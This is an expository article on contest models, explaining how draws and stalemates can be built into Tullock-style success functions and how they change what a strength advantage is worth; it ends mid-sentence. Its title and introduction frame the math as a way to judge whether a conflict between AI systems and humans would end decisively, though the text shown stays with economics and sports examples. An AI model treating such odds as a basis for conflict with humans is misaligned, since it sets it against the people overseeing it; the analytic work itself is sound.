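# Draws and stalemates in contest models, and whether a conflict between AI and humans would end decisively

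## What is a contest model, and what does it mean for a contest to be drawn?

A contest model is a mathematical description of a rivalry in which each side spends unrecoverable resources to improve its chance of winning a prize. Much of the early work concerned lobbying, where firms spend money to win a favour from a government, but the same mathematics applies to many other rivalries. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) lists military combat, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry.

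Economists' contest models usually assume that somebody wins. That assumption doesn't matter for a raffle, but it does when asking whether the stronger side in a war, or in a conflict between AI systems and humans, would defeat the weaker one, because a model that leaves out stalemates can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

### Two sides and one prize

Suppose two sides want the same oilfield, and no court or government can decide between them. Each buys weapons. The winner takes the whole field, and neither side recovers what it spent. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) use a case like this as their simplest model of fighting over a resource.

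We measure the two outlays, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in units of the prize, so the oilfield is worth 1. If side 1 wins with probability $p_1$, its expected net gain is $p_1 - x_1$.

The model still needs a rule that connects weapons to winning. Economists call it the contest success function: the rule that turns the contestants' efforts into each one's probability of winning (or, on a different reading, into each one's share of the prize). The standard rule comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying:

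$$p_1 = \frac{x_1^r}{x_1^r + x_2^r}$$

With $r = 1$ this is a raffle in which money buys tickets. A side that buys two thirds of the tickets has a two-thirds chance of winning. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón applies this version to two political parties that buy advertising to win office.

The decisiveness exponent, $r$, determines how much a difference in effort affects each side's chance of winning. If side 1 spends twice as much as side 2, it wins 59% of the time when $r$ is 0.5, 67% when $r$ is 1, 80% when $r$ is 2, and 99.9% when $r$ is 10. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) point out in *Technologies of Conflict* that the contest approaches a lottery in which strength doesn't matter as $r$ nears zero, and that the stronger side becomes certain to win as $r$ grows without limit. According to Hirshleifer, Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, published in 1916, belong at the second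 extreme because the larger force, once adjusted for fighting quality, always wins.

The same rule can be used to predict how much each side spends. Side 1 gains from buying more weapons as long as an extra unit of spending adds more than one unit to its expected winnings. When both sides spend the same amount $x$, an extra unit adds $r/(4x)$, so they stop buying at $x = r/4$ (Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive this for exponents up to 1). With $r = 1$, each side spends a quarter of the oilfield's value, wins half the time, and expects to net a quarter. If the two could split the field and trust each other not to arm, each would get half.

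### The strength ratio

Most of what follows from Tullock's formula depends on a single number. The strength ratio, $R$, is the stronger side's effective strength divided by the weaker side's, after any exponent on effort. If side 1 is the stronger, then $R = (x_1/x_2)^r$, and the formula shrinks to

$$p_1 = \frac{R}{R+1}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{R+1}$$

If a unit of effort helps one side more than the other, as it often does for a defender, the modeler multiplies that side's strength by a weight before taking the ratio. The sides are at parity when $R = 1$.

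| Strength ratio R | Spending ratio needed if r = 1 | Spending ratio needed if r = 2 | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Going from parity to a twofold advantage raises the stronger side's chance of winning by 17 percentage points, while going from a tenfold to a hundredfold advantage raises it by only 8, because there is little left to gain. The formula also leaves out draws, in which an attack fails but neither side wins. Whenever the stronger side doesn't win, the weaker side wins outright, which happens one time in five at $R = 4$.

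These figures depend on an assumption about the shape of the function, and nobody has measured that shape with much confidence. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, report that critics see no obvious reason for Tullock's formula to govern both wars between states and sporting competitions. They consider this criticism somewhat unfair because theorists have derived the common formulas from more basic principles. Empirical support is weaker. Jia and Skaperdas found only a small body of estimates for warfare, and the Second World War entries in the main data set on battles give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so researchers can't use them to test a formula based on the difference.

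Hirshleifer had proposed such a formula. The chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' forces, and a side that commits nothing still has some chance, or some share, of success. Under Tullock's rule, that side loses everything if its opponent commits anything. Hirshleifer expected the ratio version to suit something like an idealised battle, on uniform ground, with full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He thought the difference version more apt where the weaker side has refuges, or the victor tires and gets distracted. Some fights would probably end without a winner under those conditions, but in his formula, as in Tullock's, the two sides' probabilities of winning add up to one, which leaves no probability for a draw.

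### Why somebody always wins

A contest success function is usually defined as a set of winning probabilities that add up to one. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, still uses this definition and relaxes the requirement that they add up to one only in an extension. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019), in *Contests with draws*, call contests that meet this requirement exhaustive, meaning that the contestants together always receive the whole prize.

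A derivation of Tullock's formula that Jia and Skaperdas describe shows why the formula doesn't allow for draws. Each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random number representing luck, and the side with the higher performance wins, however small the difference. Because luck varies on a continuous scale, the chance that the two performances are exactly equal is zero. To allow for draws, the modeller has to add something, such as a margin by which one side must outperform the other to win.

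The assumption that someone must win is exactly right for a lottery, since the organiser keeps pulling tickets until there is a winner. A war has no organiser to force a result, and both armies may run out of the means to advance. Garfinkel and Skaperdas set the chance of an impasse to zero for most of their survey, but they concede that a battle could well leave the adversaries in the bargaining position they held before it. Similarly, a jury may fail to agree on a verdict in a lawsuit, and the rules of football allow a match to end level.

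To make room for such cases, let the winning probabilities add up to less than one, as Blavatskyy (2010), in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*, does, and call the remainder the draw probability:

$$p_d = 1 - p_1 - p_2$$

This gives the probability that nobody wins a round, but the modeller has to state separately what the contestants then receive. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak use a draw prize, δ, which each contestant receives if the round is drawn. The winner's prize is 1 and the loser's is 0, so side 1's expected payoff becomes $p_1 + \delta p_d - x_1$. In football leagues that award three points for a win and one for a draw, δ is 1/3. Under the older rule of two points for a win, it was 1/2.

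### A chance of everything, or a slice every time

A contest can also end without a total victory or a draw. Hirshleifer allowed $p_1$ to be read as side 1's probability of winning an either-or competition, or as the proportion of the prize that side 1 takes in a contest whose outcome varies continuously.

In the oilfield example with $R = 4$, the weaker side gets the whole field one time in five and otherwise nothing on the probability reading, while on the share reading it gets a fifth of the field every time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that for sides that care only about the average, the two readings give the same expected payoff, and so the same incentive to arm. They add that the actual outcomes can be very different.

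The equivalence no longer holds if the sides dislike risk. Suppose the weaker side values a holding at its square root, so that the first barrels of oil matter more to it than the last. A guaranteed fifth of the field is then worth 0.45 to it, while a one-in-five chance of the whole field is worth only 0.20. The sides' behaviour can also change. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages show that in their difference-based formula, each side's best effort does not depend on what the other side does, provided that $p$ is a probability. That result no longer holds if $p$ is a share and the sides value each addition to their holdings less than the last.

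The choice of reading matters even more for whether a conflict ends decisively, meaning that the loser can no longer contest control afterwards. Under the probability reading, the stronger side has a 99% chance of taking everything when $R = 100$. Under the share reading, it is certain to get 99% of the prize, but the weaker side keeps the last 1%, which may or may not be enough to continue resisting. Anyone who quotes "0.99" from a contest model has to say which reading they mean.

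In Hirshleifer's own worked example, the weaker side keeps part of the prize even though it has submitted and the contest is not drawn. One side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. Under his difference-based rule, the first spends about 66 and the second gives up and spends nothing, but the second still ends with a share of 6.7%. Hirshleifer explains that even a victor who meets no resistance finds it costly to locate and extract all the spoils.

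### Four outcomes that people call a draw

When a round really does end without a winner, the word "draw" can still cover quite different situations.

A draw can mean that nobody gets the prize. An auctioneer keeps the item if no bid meets the reserve price, and a government may decide not to grant the favour that lobbyists were paying for. In these cases δ = 0, and each side gets the same payoff as if it had lost.

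A draw may restore the status quo. Each side then returns to the part of the disputed prize it held before the fight, its status quo share, $q$. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak interpret draws in wars this way. The two shares need not be equal, so for a defender who already holds nine tenths of the territory, a draw is nearly as good as a victory.

Fighting may ruin both sides by destroying them or what they were fighting over. Garfinkel and Skaperdas count destruction among the reasons adversaries prefer to settle, and Chang and Luo (2017) study it in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*. A draw of this kind can be worse than defeat, in which case δ is below zero.

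A draw may also leave the fight unfinished. It is then worth as much as the next round, minus the cost of fighting that round. A draw followed by another round is a refought draw, and one that ends the contest is a final draw. Neither is by itself a standoff, which is a lasting state in which both sides survive, keep some of what is disputed, and cannot remove each other. A draw is the result of only one round, and if another follows, one side may still win it.

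Much depends on what a draw means, as some invented figures show. If 30% of rounds end in a draw and the stronger side keeps its four-to-one odds in the rounds that someone wins, it wins 56% of all rounds and the weaker side wins 14%.

| What the draw means | Worth to the stronger side | Worth to the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the prize (δ = 0) | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Status quo, each side held half | 0.71 | 0.29 |
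| Status quo, the weaker side held 80% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Both ruined, each losing as much as the prize is worth (δ = −1) | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Unfinished, refought at the same odds until somebody wins | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The three probabilities are the same in every row of the table, but the values differ. The values don't account for effort, including effort in the extra rounds in the last row. In that row, draws don't affect who eventually wins, so the values match those of the original formula. In the row above it, the weaker side would do better to hand over the prize without a fight, and the stronger side loses two thirds of the value of its advantage.

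Real cases can fit more than one of the four meanings. The Korean War fits three, since it stopped in 1953 with the front near the old border, without a peace treaty, and after enormous destruction. Theorists do not always keep the meanings apart either. Yu's extension puts drawn chess games, unsold auction items and committees that name several co-winners into one "null" outcome. Grouping them is harmless when only the probabilities matter, but their payoffs differ. A chess player gets half a point for a draw, a bidder gets nothing from an unsold item, and a co-winner may get nearly everything.

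A theorem about contests with draws therefore holds only for the kind of draw its author assumed in the payoffs. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak restrict δ to values between 0 and 1 and give every contestant the same δ. Their results apply to football, which fits the restriction exactly, and to a war that ends with each side back in its own half of the territory. They do not apply to a war that leaves both sides worse off than surrender would have, or to one in which the side that held most of the territory is content with the status quo.

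## How can a draw be written into a contest success function?

A contest model with draws needs a rule for how large the draw probability $p_d$ is and how it changes when one side buys more weapons. Economists have proposed three main rules. Each adds a single number to Tullock's raffle to control how often a round ends in a draw. The rules are based on different explanations of why nobody wins, so they imply different ways to make draws rarer.

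To compare the rules, we set $r = 1$ and have each side spend a quarter of the prize's value, the amount Tullock's formula predicts. We then adjust each rule so that half of these evenly matched rounds end in a draw. We chose one half for convenience, and it is not an estimate for any real contest.

### Nature as a third contestant

Suppose the organiser of the raffle puts some tickets of its own into the drum, and nobody gets the prize if one of those comes out. If the organiser's tickets number $z$, then

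$$p_1 = \frac{x_1^r}{z + x_1^r + x_2^r}, \qquad p_d = \frac{z}{z + x_1^r + x_2^r}$$

A more general version replaces $x_i^r$ with any increasing function $f_i(x_i)$, which may differ between the contestants. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, suggest treating the constant $z$ as the fixed effort of a third party, "Nature", so that a draw is a win for Nature. Under this "Nature rule", if each side spends 1/4 and $z = 1/2$, each side wins a quarter of the rounds and Nature wins the other half.

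The formula goes back to a 1979 model of patent races by the economist Glenn Loury. Suppose two firms are after the same invention. In any short interval $dt$, firm 1 makes the discovery with probability $f_1\,dt$ and firm 2 with probability $f_2\,dt$, so the chance that neither has succeeded by time $t$ is $e^{-(f_1+f_2)t}$. Firms also prefer money now to money later. If they discount the future at rate $z$, a prize of 1 that arrives at time $t$ is worth $e^{-zt}$ today. Adding up over every date at which firm 1 might succeed gives the value of its chances:

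$$\int_0^\infty f_1\, e^{-(f_1+f_2)t}\, e^{-zt}\, dt = \frac{f_1}{z + f_1 + f_2}$$

Jia and colleagues report a payoff of this form from a later patent-race model by Baye and Hoppe. Somebody eventually makes the discovery in such a race, so strictly speaking there is no draw, and $z$ measures how much of the prize's value is lost during the wait. But the algebra would be the same if the firms were perfectly patient and an outside event, arriving at rate $z$, closed the market and left both with nothing, which would be a real draw with δ = 0.

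An organiser may also choose $z$. In a 1998 model by Dasgupta and Nti, which Jia and colleagues summarise, an organiser who cares almost entirely about how hard the contestants work sets $z$ to zero. An organiser who values the prize enough prefers a positive $z$, because they keep the prize if there is a draw.

Blavatskyy gave the formula a different kind of support, by deriving it from axioms, which are general conditions that a contest ought to meet. Yu restates three of them:

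- A contestant's chance of winning rises with its own effort.
- Given that no rival has won, the chance that a contestant has won depends only on that contestant's own effort. This is draw independence.
- If every contestant multiplies its effort by the same number, the ratio between any two winning chances stays the same. This is relative homogeneity.

For two sides, the formula follows from draw independence and relative homogeneity. If side 2 hasn't won, either side 1 has won or the round is a draw. Draw independence means that the odds between those two outcomes, $p_1/p_d$, depend only on $x_1$, so we can write them as $f_1(x_1)$. Likewise, $p_2/p_d = f_2(x_2)$. The three probabilities add up to one, so $p_d(1 + f_1 + f_2) = 1$, which is the Nature rule with $z = 1$. Relative homogeneity then requires $f_1/f_2$ to stay the same when both efforts grow in proportion. Only power functions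 with a common exponent do that, so $f_i = a_i x_i^r$, where $a_i$ is a weight for contestant $i$. Jia and colleagues note that setting $z = 1$ doesn't really restrict the formula, since multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by any positive number gives the same probabilities with a different $z$.

Nature's wins lower both sides' chances of winning in the same proportion, so $p_1/p_2$ is still the strength ratio $R$, as in Tullock's formula. But a side that spends 1/4 against an opponent that spends nothing now wins only a third of the time, whereas under Tullock's formula it always wins. That makes sense for an army that has to cross a mountain range or a firm looking for a drug that may not exist, but less sense for a football team whose opponents don't turn up.

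### A margin of victory

A draw may instead mean that neither side led by enough to win. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak trace this idea back at least to a 1983 article by Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz about workers who compete for a reward, in which a worker wins only by outproducing the rival by a set amount. In some later models, luck plays no part, and the contest is a draw whenever the two efforts are within a threshold of each other. Jia's *Contests with the Probability of a Draw* (2012) presents a version that includes luck.

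His approach starts from the derivation of Tullock's formula that multiplies each side's strength by luck. Luck must follow an inverse exponential distribution to give the formula exactly. The calculation is easier to follow as a race in which each side's finishing time is random and side $i$ finishes at rate $x_i^r$, so a side with twice the rate takes half as long on average. The probability that side 1 finishes first is then $x_1^r/(x_1^r + x_2^r)$.

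Now suppose that finishing first isn't enough, and that side 1 has to finish in less than $1/c$ of side 2's time, where $c$ is at least 1. This is the same as multiplying side 1's time by $c$ and asking whether it still finishes first. Multiplying its time by $c$ divides its rate by $c$, so

$$p_1 = \frac{x_1^r/c}{x_1^r/c + x_2^r} = \frac{x_1^r}{x_1^r + c\,x_2^r}$$

Side 2 faces the same requirement, and any round in which neither side meets it is a draw. Call this the margin rule. When $c = 1$ it reduces to Tullock's formula. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, write out the draw probability, which in terms of the strength ratio becomes

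$$p_d = \frac{(c^2-1)R}{(R+c)(1+cR)}$$

At parity this equals $(c-1)/(c+1)$, so half of all even rounds end in a draw when $c = 3$.

A side wins if it performs at least $m$ times as well as its rival, where $c = m^r$. With $r = 1$ and $c = 3$, the winner has to do three times as well. Such a lead is common even between equals, because luck in this model varies so much that its distribution has no finite average when $r = 1$. Anyone who wants to set $c$ from a real margin, such as a lead in goals or casualties, first has to know how much luck affects that measure.

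Nalebuff and Stiglitz described the margin as an amount, and the margin in Jia's formula is a multiple. The choice matters more than it might seem to. Suppose that side 1 has to beat a rival whose strength counts as $x_2^r + z$ instead of $c\,x_2^r$. Then

$$p_1 = \frac{x_1^r}{x_1^r + (x_2^r + z)}$$

which is the Nature rule again. Jia and colleagues report both formulas as results of the same approach, and with more contestants each extra rival adds another $z$ to the denominator. A fixed margin matters less as the contestants grow. A required lead of ten tanks rules out most victories between armies of twenty tanks and hardly any between armies of twenty thousand, whereas a required lead of 50% is as hard to achieve in either case. (The algebra works because the margin is added to the rival's strength before luck comes in. Demanding a fixed gap between the two performances themselves gives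 a messier formula.)

The margin rule depends more on its assumption about luck than the Nature rule does. In 2019, Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak knew of no axiomatic derivation for a contest with draws except their own and Blavatskyy's. They also point out that Jia's formulas fail a standard condition called effort independence, under which a third contestant shouldn't affect the ratio between two others' chances. With $c = 3$ and strengths of 2 and 1, the stronger of two contestants is 2.8 times as likely to win as the weaker. If a third contestant with a strength of 10 joins, the ratio falls to 2.1. This problem can't arise with only two sides, but it would in a war with several independent armies.

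### Winning every task

Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak take a different approach, which they illustrate with two candidates for a promotion. The employer compares the candidates on two tasks, A and B, and each task always has a winner. A candidate who wins both tasks is promoted, but if each candidate wins one, neither is promoted.

| | Candidate 1 wins B | Candidate 2 wins B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 wins A | Candidate 1 gets the promotion | Draw |
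| Candidate 2 wins A | Draw | Candidate 2 gets the promotion |

If candidate 1 wins each task with probability $s_1$, the chance of winning both is $s_1^2$. With $k$ tasks, it is

$$p_1 = s_1^k, \qquad s_1 = \frac{x_1^r}{x_1^r + x_2^r}$$

We can call this the sweep rule, since the winner has to win every task. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak call the contest that determines $s_1$ a "ghost contest". It never ends in a draw, and the contestants' efforts affect the final result only through it. Equally matched contestants draw half of the time when there are two tasks and three quarters of the time when there are three.

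Multiplying the probabilities assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on the other. If the same manager judges both tasks and happens to like one candidate, that candidate is more likely to win both, and split results become rarer. If all luck were shared between the tasks, there would be no draws. The number of tasks gives the right $k$ only when the tasks are independent. That is doubtful for an army that has to win on land and at sea, because a defeat at sea may well cut off the troops on land.

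The exponent doesn't have to be a whole number. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak reason that a football team's chance of winning has to rise more than in proportion to its share of ball possession, because otherwise the two teams' chances would add up to one and there would be no draws. If each team $i$ wins with probability $s_i^{1.5}$, where $s_i$ is its share of possession, two teams with equal possession each win about 35% of the time and draw about 29% of the time.

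The possession example also explains their main axiom, weak exhaustivity. Under weak exhaustivity the chances of winning may add up to less than one, but behind them lies some scarce resource that the contestants always divide completely. Possession plays this part in football. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak also suggest territory in a war, the jury's attention in a trial, and control over members of parliament in lobbying. The axiom further requires that a 1% increase in a contestant's share of the resource always raises its chance of winning by the same percentage, however much it already holds. That percentage is $k$. For two sides the axiom therefore amounts to

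$$p_1^{1/k} + p_2^{1/k} = 1$$

and with $k = 2$ the square roots of the two winning chances always add up to one.

A more equal division of the resource therefore makes a draw more likely. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak give an example with $k = 2$ and three contestants. If they hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the resource, their chances of winning are 25%, 9% and 4%, which leaves a 62% chance of a draw. If the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%, the chance of a draw rises to 64.5%.

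The other axioms are more familiar. The contestants' chances of winning can't add up to more than one, contestants who swap efforts also swap chances, more effort improves a contestant's chance, and a contestant that makes no effort can't beat one that makes some. The last axiom is effort independence. With three or more contestants, the only formula that satisfies all the axioms is $s_i^k$, where $s_i$ is the contestant's share of total strength. With only two, effort independence rules nothing out, so $s_1$ can take many other forms. For a war between two sides, the axioms therefore justify raising $s_1$ to the power $k$, but they don't show that $s_1$ must be Tullock's formula.

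The constant percentage is also an assumption made for convenience, and Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak say that researchers should test it in each application. It seems doubtful in a war, because the last tenth of a country's territory may contain the capital or only desert.

### What happens when both sides double their effort

At the settings above, evenly matched sides draw half of the time under all three rules when each side spends a quarter of the prize's value. The rules give different chances of a draw once both sides spend more.

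| Each side spends | Draws, Nature rule (z = 1/2) | Draws, margin rule (c = 3) | Draws, sweep rule (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Under the Nature rule, an arms race makes a decisive result more likely even though neither side gains on the other, because both sides' efforts grow while Nature's stays the same. The margin and sweep rules depend only on the ratio of the two efforts, so doubling both does not change the chance of a draw.

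Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak report that Peeters and Szymanski objected to the Nature rule on these grounds in 2014. They argued that one would expect two sports teams to draw more often when they have invested similar amounts in talent, whatever the total. Under the Nature rule, two rich clubs would draw less often than two poor ones.

A further objection is that when $r = 1$, the Nature rule's draw probability $p_d$ depends only on total spending, $x_1 + x_2$, and not on how evenly matched the teams are. If one team spends 0.45 and the other 0.05, they draw half of the time, the same as if each spent 0.25. Under the margin and sweep rules, this mismatch ends in a draw only about one time in five. With $r$ below 1, draws under the Nature rule are slightly more likely in the mismatch than between equal teams.

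The trouble comes from draw independence, the assumption that if the opponents didn't win, the chance that your own team won rather than drew doesn't depend on their effort. This is hard to believe in football, where a team can spend most of a match preventing the other side from scoring and have no real prospect of winning itself. Suppose team 2 doubles its effort from 1/4 to 1/2 and team 1 stays at 1/4. Under the Nature rule, team 1 still wins a third of the matches that team 2 fails to win, but under the sweep rule that share falls from a third to a fifth, because some of team 2's extra effort turns team 1's victories into draws.

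This kind of defensive effort also matters in war. If each army's trenches make it harder for the other to advance, doubling both armies may leave the front where it was, so a rule based on the ratio of efforts is the better choice. The Nature rule suits a stalemate that comes from outside the contest, such as from terrain, distance or a shortage of supplies, which enough effort on either side could overcome. Goel and Goyal build the football view into their analysis of contests based on the ratio of efforts by assuming from the start that ties become more likely as the efforts get closer to equal. This assumption is reasonable for the sports they have in mind.

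### Judges who can't tell the difference

Statisticians had met the same problem decades earlier, when they asked people to compare things in pairs. A judge tastes two wines and says which is better, and the statistician estimates each wine's quality from many such verdicts. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which item 1 beats item 2 with probability $\gamma_1/(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)$, where $\gamma_i$ measures the merit of item $i$. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, dates the model to at least 1929. It is Tullock's formula with merit in place of strength, except that a wine's merit is a fixed quantity to be estimated, while contestants choose their effort.

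Judges sometimes can't decide. In 1967, Rao and Kupper dealt with this by supposing that the judge estimates the difference between the two merits on a logarithmic scale, makes some error, and declares a tie if the estimate falls below a threshold. As Hunter sets it out, their formula for a win is

$$p_1 = \frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_1 + \theta\gamma_2}$$

with $\theta$ greater than 1. This is the margin rule, with $\theta$ for $c$ and $\gamma_i$ for $x_i^r$, and it came 45 years before Jia's article. A threshold on a logarithmic scale is a required ratio on the ordinary scale, which explains why the two stories lead to the same formula.

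Davidson proposed another solution in 1970. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, so that the three outcomes stand in the ratio

$$p_1 : p_2 : p_d = \gamma_1 : \gamma_2 : \nu\sqrt{\gamma_1\gamma_2}$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. When $\nu = 2$, the three terms add up to $(\sqrt{\gamma_1} + \sqrt{\gamma_2})^2$, and therefore

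$$p_1 = \left(\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_1}}{\sqrt{\gamma_1} + \sqrt{\gamma_2}}\right)^2$$

This is the sweep rule for two tasks, with $\gamma_i$ as effort and $r = 1/2$. If the merits are 4 and 1, Davidson's ratio is 4 : 1 : 4, so item 1 wins 44% of comparisons, item 2 wins 11%, and 44% are ties. The promotion contest gives the same figures because the stronger candidate wins each task with probability 2/3. For other values of $\nu$ above zero, Davidson's formula and the sweep rule differ.

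Two authors can easily mean different things by a fourfold advantage. Davidson's merits of 4 and 1 describe the odds of winning outright, but in the same contest the strength ratio on each task is only 2. Under the sweep rule, a strength ratio of $R$ on each of $k$ tasks makes the odds of winning outright $R^k$, which is 4 when $R$ and $k$ are both 2.

Under the Nature rule, draws leave the odds between the two sides unchanged, and an arms race makes stalemates disappear. Davidson's formula also shows that a modeller can have the first feature without the second. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* explains that Davidson started from R. Duncan Luce's condition in the theory of choice, which requires $p_1/p_2$ to equal the ratio of the merits. The Nature rule meets this condition, but Rao and Kupper's formula violates it. Davidson's formula is in effect the Nature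 rule with $z$ replaced by $\nu\sqrt{\gamma_1\gamma_2}$. This term grows in step with the merits, so doubling both merits leaves the share of ties unchanged.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the practical advantage of Davidson's version, which separates whether a comparison produces a winner from which item wins if it does. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula gives the odds for the second part. In Rao and Kupper's version, the threshold affects both parts, so changing how often ties occur also changes the odds in comparisons that produce a winner. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's approach to choices among more than two items.

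Both formulas are still used, now often to compare chatbots. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that ties are frequent in these comparisons and that earlier work counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. This method still produces a ranking, but it cannot distinguish two chatbots that always tie from two that each win half of the time.

### Draws and head starts

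Some contests always produce a winner but give one side an advantage before anyone makes an effort. In the raffle, this is a contestant who receives free tickets. If contestant $i$ gets $b_i$ free tickets, then

$$p_i = \frac{b_i + a_i x_i^r}{\sum_j (b_j + a_j x_j^r)}$$

Modellers use such head starts to represent favouritism and affirmative action, and critics have called the practice ad hoc. Yu answers them by deriving the formula from axioms, and the proof shows that a head start is closely related to a draw.

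The usual axioms rule out free tickets because they require each contestant's chance of winning to stay the same when everyone scales up their effort by the same factor. Yu gives an example in which three contestants each have one free ticket and buy 2, 1 and 0 more. The first has 3 of the 6 tickets and wins half of the time. If everyone doubles their purchases, the first has 5 of the 9 tickets and wins 56% of the time. Yu instead applies the condition to the percentage by which one contestant's effort reduces another's chance of winning, compared with making no effort. For any two contestants, the ratio between their percentages must stay the same when everyone scales up their effort. In the example, the first contestant's effort reduces the second's chance by twice the percentage that the second's effort reduces the first's, both before and after the doubling. Together with two standard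 axioms, this condition leads to the formula with free tickets, provided there are at least three contestants.

The main proof subtracts the contribution of the free tickets from each contestant's chance of winning. The remaining parts, which come from effort, add up to less than one. Yu treats the shortfall as the probability of a draw and shows that the remaining parts meet Blavatskyy's conditions, which recovers the Nature rule. The free tickets then determine who gets the prize if there is a draw.

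The same argument works in reverse, and the algebra holds for two sides as well. Start from the Nature rule and suppose that, after a draw, side 1 receives the prize with probability $q$ and side 2 with probability $1 - q$. Side 1's total chance of ending up with the prize is

$$p_1 + q\,p_d = \frac{x_1^r + qz}{z + x_1^r + x_2^r}$$

which is a contest without draws in which side 1 starts with $qz$ free tickets and side 2 with $(1-q)z$. Goel and Goyal observe that for some contests, choosing how to break ties is essentially the same as choosing head starts with a fixed total. They also mention that in boxing the champion usually keeps the title if a championship fight is drawn. With both boxers spending 1/4 and $z = 1/2$, the challenger wins a quarter of the fights, the champion wins a quarter, and the other half are draws. The champion therefore leaves with the title three times out of four,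 exactly as if the champion had started with half a ticket and no fight could end in a draw.

A defender in a war resembles the champion. If a draw restores the status quo and $q$ is side 1's status quo share, then side 1's expected share after the fighting is $p_1 + q\,p_d$. A historian who records only who controlled the territory afterwards therefore can't tell whether defenders had an advantage in battle or many attacks ended in draws. After a draw, the attacker's army may still be there and able to attack again.

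Yu also shows that a contest can have both free tickets for the contestants and a separate constant $z$ for rounds that nobody wins. The equivalence between draws and fixed head starts doesn't hold under the margin or sweep rules. If both boxers double their effort under the Nature rule, the champion keeps the title two times out of three instead of three out of four, because the free tickets count for less. Under the other two rules, the champion's chance of keeping the title stays at three out of four however hard both boxers train.

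## How does allowing draws change what a capability advantage is worth?

Under Tullock's formula, a side with four times its opponent's strength wins 80% of the time. If draws are allowed, and evenly matched opponents would draw half of their rounds, the stronger side wins between 57% and 64% of the time, depending on the rule for draws. The choice of rule matters more to the weaker side, whose chance of winning falls from 20% to 14% under the Nature rule, 8% under the margin rule and 4% under the sweep rule.

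We keep the margin rule at $c = 3$ and the sweep rule at $k = 2$. For the Nature rule, we set $z = 1$ and start each side with an effective strength of 0.5, which is the earlier example with every number doubled. The weaker side stays at 0.5 while the stronger side grows. Each cell lists the chances of a win for the stronger side, a win for the weaker side, and a draw, in that order.

| Strength ratio R | No draws | Nature rule (z = 1) | Margin rule (c = 3) | Sweep rule (k = 2) |
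|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 / 0.33 / 0 | 0.40 / 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.14 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.11 / 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0 | 0.57 / 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.57 / 0.08 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.04 / 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.91 / 0.09 / 0 | 0.77 / 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.77 / 0.03 / 0.20 | 0.83 / 0.01 / 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.99 / 0.01 / 0 | 0.97 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.003 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.0001 / 0.02 |

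The stronger side's chance of winning is the same under the Nature and margin rules. Under the Nature rule, it competes against the weaker side's 0.5 plus Nature's 1, which makes 1.5. Under the margin rule, it competes against three times the weaker side's 0.5, which also makes 1.5. In both cases

$$p_1 = \frac{R}{R+3}$$

This is Tullock's formula with the strength ratio divided by three, so a side needs a twelvefold advantage, rather than a fourfold one, to win 80% of the time.

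| Chance of outright victory | R needed, no draws | R needed, Nature and margin rules | R needed, sweep rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 18.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 297 | 198.5 |

Draws lower the stronger side's chance of victory at every strength ratio, but they also give it more to gain from becoming even stronger. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold advantage raises its chance of victory by 8 percentage points without draws, 20 points under the Nature and margin rules, and 15 under the sweep rule. Without draws, a 1% increase in strength raises the chance of victory most at parity, but the peak moves to $R = 2$ under the sweep rule and $R = 3$ under the Nature and margin rules.

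Allowing draws makes the weaker side less likely to win but also less likely to lose. At $R = 10$, it avoids defeat 9% of the time without draws, 17% under the sweep rule and 23% under the other two rules. For a defender who keeps its territory after a draw, the chance of avoiding defeat may matter more than the chance of winning.

### The odds when somebody wins

Some of the difference between the rules only becomes visible when we set the draws aside and look at the rounds that somebody won. Dividing the stronger side's chance of winning by the weaker side's gives

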